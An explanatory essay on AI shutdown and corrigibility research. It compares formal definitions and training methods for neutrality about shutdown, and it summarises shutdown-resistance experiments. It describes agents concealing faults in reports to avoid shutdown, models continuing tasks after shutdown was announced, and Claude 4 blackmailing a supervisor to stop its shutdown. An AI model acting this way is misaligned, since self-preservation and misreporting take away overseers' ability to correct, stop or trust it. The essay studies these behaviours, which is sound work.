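The honest agent's overseers always learn of a fault but let the agent run anyway one time in ten, so the probability of this mistake is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02. The concealing agent's overseers know of only half the faults, so they make this mistake half as often. After a clean audit, the chance of a hidden fault is one in nine. If L is 40, letting the agent run is worth (8/9) × 10 − (1/9) × 40, or about 4.4, so even overseers who knew that the agent always reports good news should let it run. If L is 100, letting it run is worth about −2.2, so they should stop the agent after every clean audit, but they do so only 5% of the time.

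When the loss from hidden faults is below 80, the lying agent therefore does better than the honest one. Overseers' vigilance depends on the information they have, and the lying agent controls part of it. Neither agent fully meets the definition, because it allows no lapses and these overseers sometimes let a known fault pass. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that shutdown instructability is a property of an agent together with a particular human. They also accept that it permits some manipulation if the agent does enough good to compensate, as when an agent cures cancer and manipulates someone into giving it more computing power.

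Using the definition as a training constraint is harder, since both vigilance and caution refer to people's true values. Developers who could write those values down could simply build an agent to pursue them. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan's merits or training the agent to describe its consequences. They expect that some of these would not guarantee vigilance.

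Obedience also requires an off-switch that works. The 2026 version of Nayebi's paper changes the reference for the switch-access term, described earlier, to the state the switch would be in after one step in which the agent did nothing and everything else continued. The agent is therefore idle in the comparison, not absent. This correctly avoids penalizing the agent for a switch that a storm would have broken anyway. But the term penalizes changes in either direction, so it would also penalize an agent for repairing the switch afterwards, even though Soares and colleagues wanted agents to repair safety measures.

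### Planning for both states of the button

An agent can also ignore its influence on its overseers when it plans. Carey and Everitt analyse a method called causal indifference, which is related to the path-specific objectives described earlier. It scores the agent on how well it would do its task if someone set the button to "not pressed", plus how well it would shut down if someone set it to "pressed". The agent prepares for both cases and gains nothing by making either more likely. The method gives the agent no reason to keep its overseers informed, and Carey and Everitt can prove that the agent is shutdown instructable only by assuming, among other things, that overseers will stay vigilant if the agent has no interest in influencing them.

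A related design, proposed on a research forum, splits the agent into two subagents. One wants to do the task and plans under do(button not pressed), while the other wants to shut down and plans under do(button pressed). Each can veto any action, and if they disagree the agent takes a default action. Each is certain that its assumption about the button is correct, so they readily agree to give control to whichever turns out to be right. Until then, the agent can only take actions that both consider at least as good as the default. This should stop the agent from building a successor that ignores the button, since the shutdown subagent would veto the plan.

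The intervention matters here. Suppose the subagents instead conditioned on *observing* the button, and thought three outcomes equally likely:

| Outcome | Value to task subagent | Value to shutdown subagent |
|---|---|---|
| Someone presses the button | 0 | 0 |
| Nobody presses the button | 0 | 0 |
| The agent gains control of the button | 6 | −6 |

If they agree to leave the button unpressed in the third outcome, the task subagent's expected value given no press rises from 0 to 3. The shutdown subagent's expected value given a press rises from −3 to 0, because the bad outcome is no longer among the cases it considers. Both would therefore favor taking control of the button. Under do(), neither believes the agent can affect the button, so neither expects to gain from trying to control it.

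The proposers are least sure that the agent won't manipulate the button, because deals with outside agents that don't share its assumptions might restore its incentive to do so. The agent would also take bad bets, since it acts as though the button had nothing to do with the person who presses it. The default is hard to choose, because if doing nothing fully satisfies the shutdown subagent, it will veto all useful work. And the design doesn't make the agent look after the button or the people who operate it. In the purchasing example, both subagents assume that reports can't affect the shutdown decision, so they would agree to drop the reports if writing them took any effort.

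### Preferences between runs of the same length

Thornley's own response to the shutdown theorems is to drop their assumption that an agent's preferences rank every pair of outcomes. A trajectory is everything that happens from the agent's start until its shutdown. Under "preferences only between same-length trajectories", the agent has many preferences between trajectories of the same length and none between trajectories of different lengths. Having no preference between two options means choosing between them at random.

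Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards Shutdownable Agents* what this should lead to when outcomes are uncertain. Given some further conditions, the agent works out, for each possible length, how well an option would do if the run lasted that long, then adds up the results without weighting them by the probability of each length.

For example, suppose the purchasing agent might run for a short time or a long time, and its work is worth 4 in a short run and 10 in a long one. If it leaves its overseers alone, the two are equally likely. It could instead adopt a scheme that cuts the chance of a short run to 0.1 but reduces the value of its work by 1 in either case. An ordinary maximiser compares 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7 with 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 and adopts the scheme. The neutral agent behaves as though nothing it did could change how long it will run. It compares the unweighted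 sums, 4 + 10 = 14 and 3 + 9 = 12, and leaves its overseers alone.

This test compares two courses of action by the same running agent and doesn't require an estimate of P_base. But it only stops the agent from giving up resources to influence its overseers. A false report uses almost none, so the totals are the same whether the agent confesses a fault or conceals it, and it has no reason to prefer honesty. If writing up the fault takes time that it could spend on purchasing, it will conceal the fault.

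Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, introduced a way to train for this property and tried it on simple agents collecting coins in a small grid. The agent goes through the same grid many times without remembering its earlier runs. Its reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

where i is the number of the current run, a is how many earlier runs had the length it has just chosen, k is the number of lengths available, m is the most it could collect in a run of that length, and λ is a constant below 1. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second run has its reward multiplied by about 0.95, and one that switches has it multiplied by about 1.05. Since it can't remember what it chose before, the best it can do is choose each length half the time and collect as much as possible within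 it.

Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks instead of these simple agents, and tested them on grids they had not seen in training. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. Agents trained with the new reward collected 74% of the coins available for the episode length they chose, compared with 67% and 64% for two kinds of ordinarily trained agent. The ordinarily trained agents almost always chose the same length in a given grid, while agents trained with the new reward varied it.

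They also fine-tuned a small language model, then offered it 100 chances to influence a human overseer. Influencing the overseer promised more reward overall but less reward for a run of any given length. A model trained with the ordinary reward took the chance 91% of the time, and one trained with the new reward took it 47% of the time. This is a large drop, but a properly neutral agent would never take the chance, and a model that had only learned to pick at random would take it about 50% of the time.

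A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* addresses that doubt with two larger models and 500 prompts in which the model can pay to change when shutdown happens. After training, the average probability of paying fell from 0.62 to 0.30 for Qwen3-8B and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing at random would have raised the Llama figure towards 0.5. Paying was each model's most likely choice on more than half the prompts before training and on 1% or fewer afterwards.

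In the control tests, the trained Qwen model was close to indifferent when influencing shutdown carried no penalty, and it favored influencing shutdown when doing so also improved the score at every length. An agent with these preferences should behave this way, and the same behavior could lead the purchasing agent to send false reports. The Llama model stayed reluctant in both cases, which is safer here but suggests that it had learned something other than the intended rule.

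Thorstad objects that agents like this sacrifice too much performance. Suppose an agent can collect a coin worth 2 in a short run, or press the delay button and collect one worth 4. An ordinary agent gets 4 every time, and a neutral one averages 3. If the second coin were worth 100, the neutral agent would average 51. With two possible run lengths, the neutral agent never loses more than half of what the ordinary agent gets, but with ten it could lose up to nine tenths. Thorstad compares the neutral agent's reasoning to that of someone who refuses to pay taxes because, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off with the money. This ignores that refusing makes jail more likely.

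Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, and that maximising the total number of coins would bring back a preference for longer runs. They expect neutral agents to be useful in realistic settings, much as a person who was sure they couldn't affect when they died could still do good work. They had not yet tested this. The objection is strongest for jobs that require an agent to keep itself running. It matters less for purchasing, because the firm can renew the agent whenever it likes.

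### What the agent is trying to do

Thornley's second requirement restricts only what the agent *tries* to do about the button, as does Thorstad's version, which applies only in specified circumstances. Both therefore permit influence that is only a side effect. Soares and colleagues describe an agent that impresses its programmers by taking care over safety. This agent passes both tests without anyone having to set a tolerance or choose a baseline.

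Thorstad replies to Thornley's theorems that an agent may well change course once someone asks it to stop. Thorstad's example is a dog that would rather eat the disgusting thing it has picked up, but drops it when told to. This reply doesn't help with this part of the ban, which applies before anyone has asked, because the dog still has a reason to eat where its owner can't see.

Aims are also hard to observe. Carey and Everitt chose a definition based on behaviour partly so that testers would not need to see an agent's internals or assume that it maximises anything. None of these papers gives a procedure for testing intent, but a firm could try changing what the agent stands to gain by hiding its faults. In randomly chosen weeks, it could truthfully tell the agent that the overseers have already decided whether it will run next month. If the agent reports its faults in those weeks and hides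 them in the others, it is probably hiding them to avoid shutdown.

An agent that always reports good news out of habit, because training rewarded cheerful reports, would do so in both kinds of week. The test would find no attempt to influence the overseers, though they would be as badly informed as if there had been one. A capable agent might also recognise the test and conceal its faults in both kinds of week. The firm also has to mean what it says, which is difficult if a serious fault turns up in one of those weeks. An emergency override would solve that problem, but the agent could then still gain by hiding the worst faults.

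### What shutdown experiments vary

Most experiments on shutdown resistance keep the same model and change its instructions. In the best-known experiment, which Thorstad describes, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

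Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When prompted to comply with shutdown, o3 resisted 2% of the time, GPT-5 never did, and Grok 4 still did 72% of the time. Grok 4's rate fell only to 67% when the prompt explained that shutdown came before finishing the task, but it fell to 2% when the prompt said that this took priority over "literally any other instruction". Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind then told three leading models to let the shutdown happen by continuing to ask for the next problem, and resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they told the models that the shutdown was meant to replace them with a more capable system.

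Comparing instructions in this way helps distinguish a misunderstanding from a settled aim. If a model stops resisting once someone explains what to do, it was probably trying to reconcile two instructions. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence for the kind of resistance that could lead to catastrophe, which is fair because they come from a single harmless task.

Biyani and colleagues later varied whether the model could check who had sent the request. In their main tests, whose low overall rates appear earlier, the model could verify a signature. When it could not, refusals on one set of command-line tasks rose from 11.7% to 47.5% for Qwen 3.8 27B and from 0% to 23% for Claude Fable 5. The models that obeyed most readily were also easy to fool. When the researchers hid a fake shutdown request in a file, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs, while Qwen never stopped.

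A signed request doesn't guarantee that a model will comply. In tests built from real developers' conversations, about 61% of refusals came after the model had confirmed that the request was genuine. Some models said that they wanted to finish first. When there was no way to check a signature, the model neither stopped nor formally refused in 77% of failures to comply, so a monitor that looked only for refusals would have missed these failures.

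In all these tests, the order has already been given or announced. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent that manipulated its operator into never asking would score as fully compliant. An experiment that Thorstad recounts comes closer to testing for such manipulation. Anthropic's Claude 4 read invented emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down that afternoon and was having an affair, and it threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor called off the shutdown. A threat like this is easy to recognise as interference without a baseline, but it is harder to tell whether a slightly reassuring weekly report is interference.

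Biyani and colleagues recommend tests in which the agent can influence whether and when a request arrives. Testers could then count how often requests arrive, but they would also need to know how often requests would have arrived without the agent's influence. If they script the operator, they can calculate this from the operator's rule, just as the 0.9 and 0.05 in the purchasing example give a baseline of 0.22 for honest reports. Real overseers have no written rule, so a firm would have to estimate how they decide by experiment.
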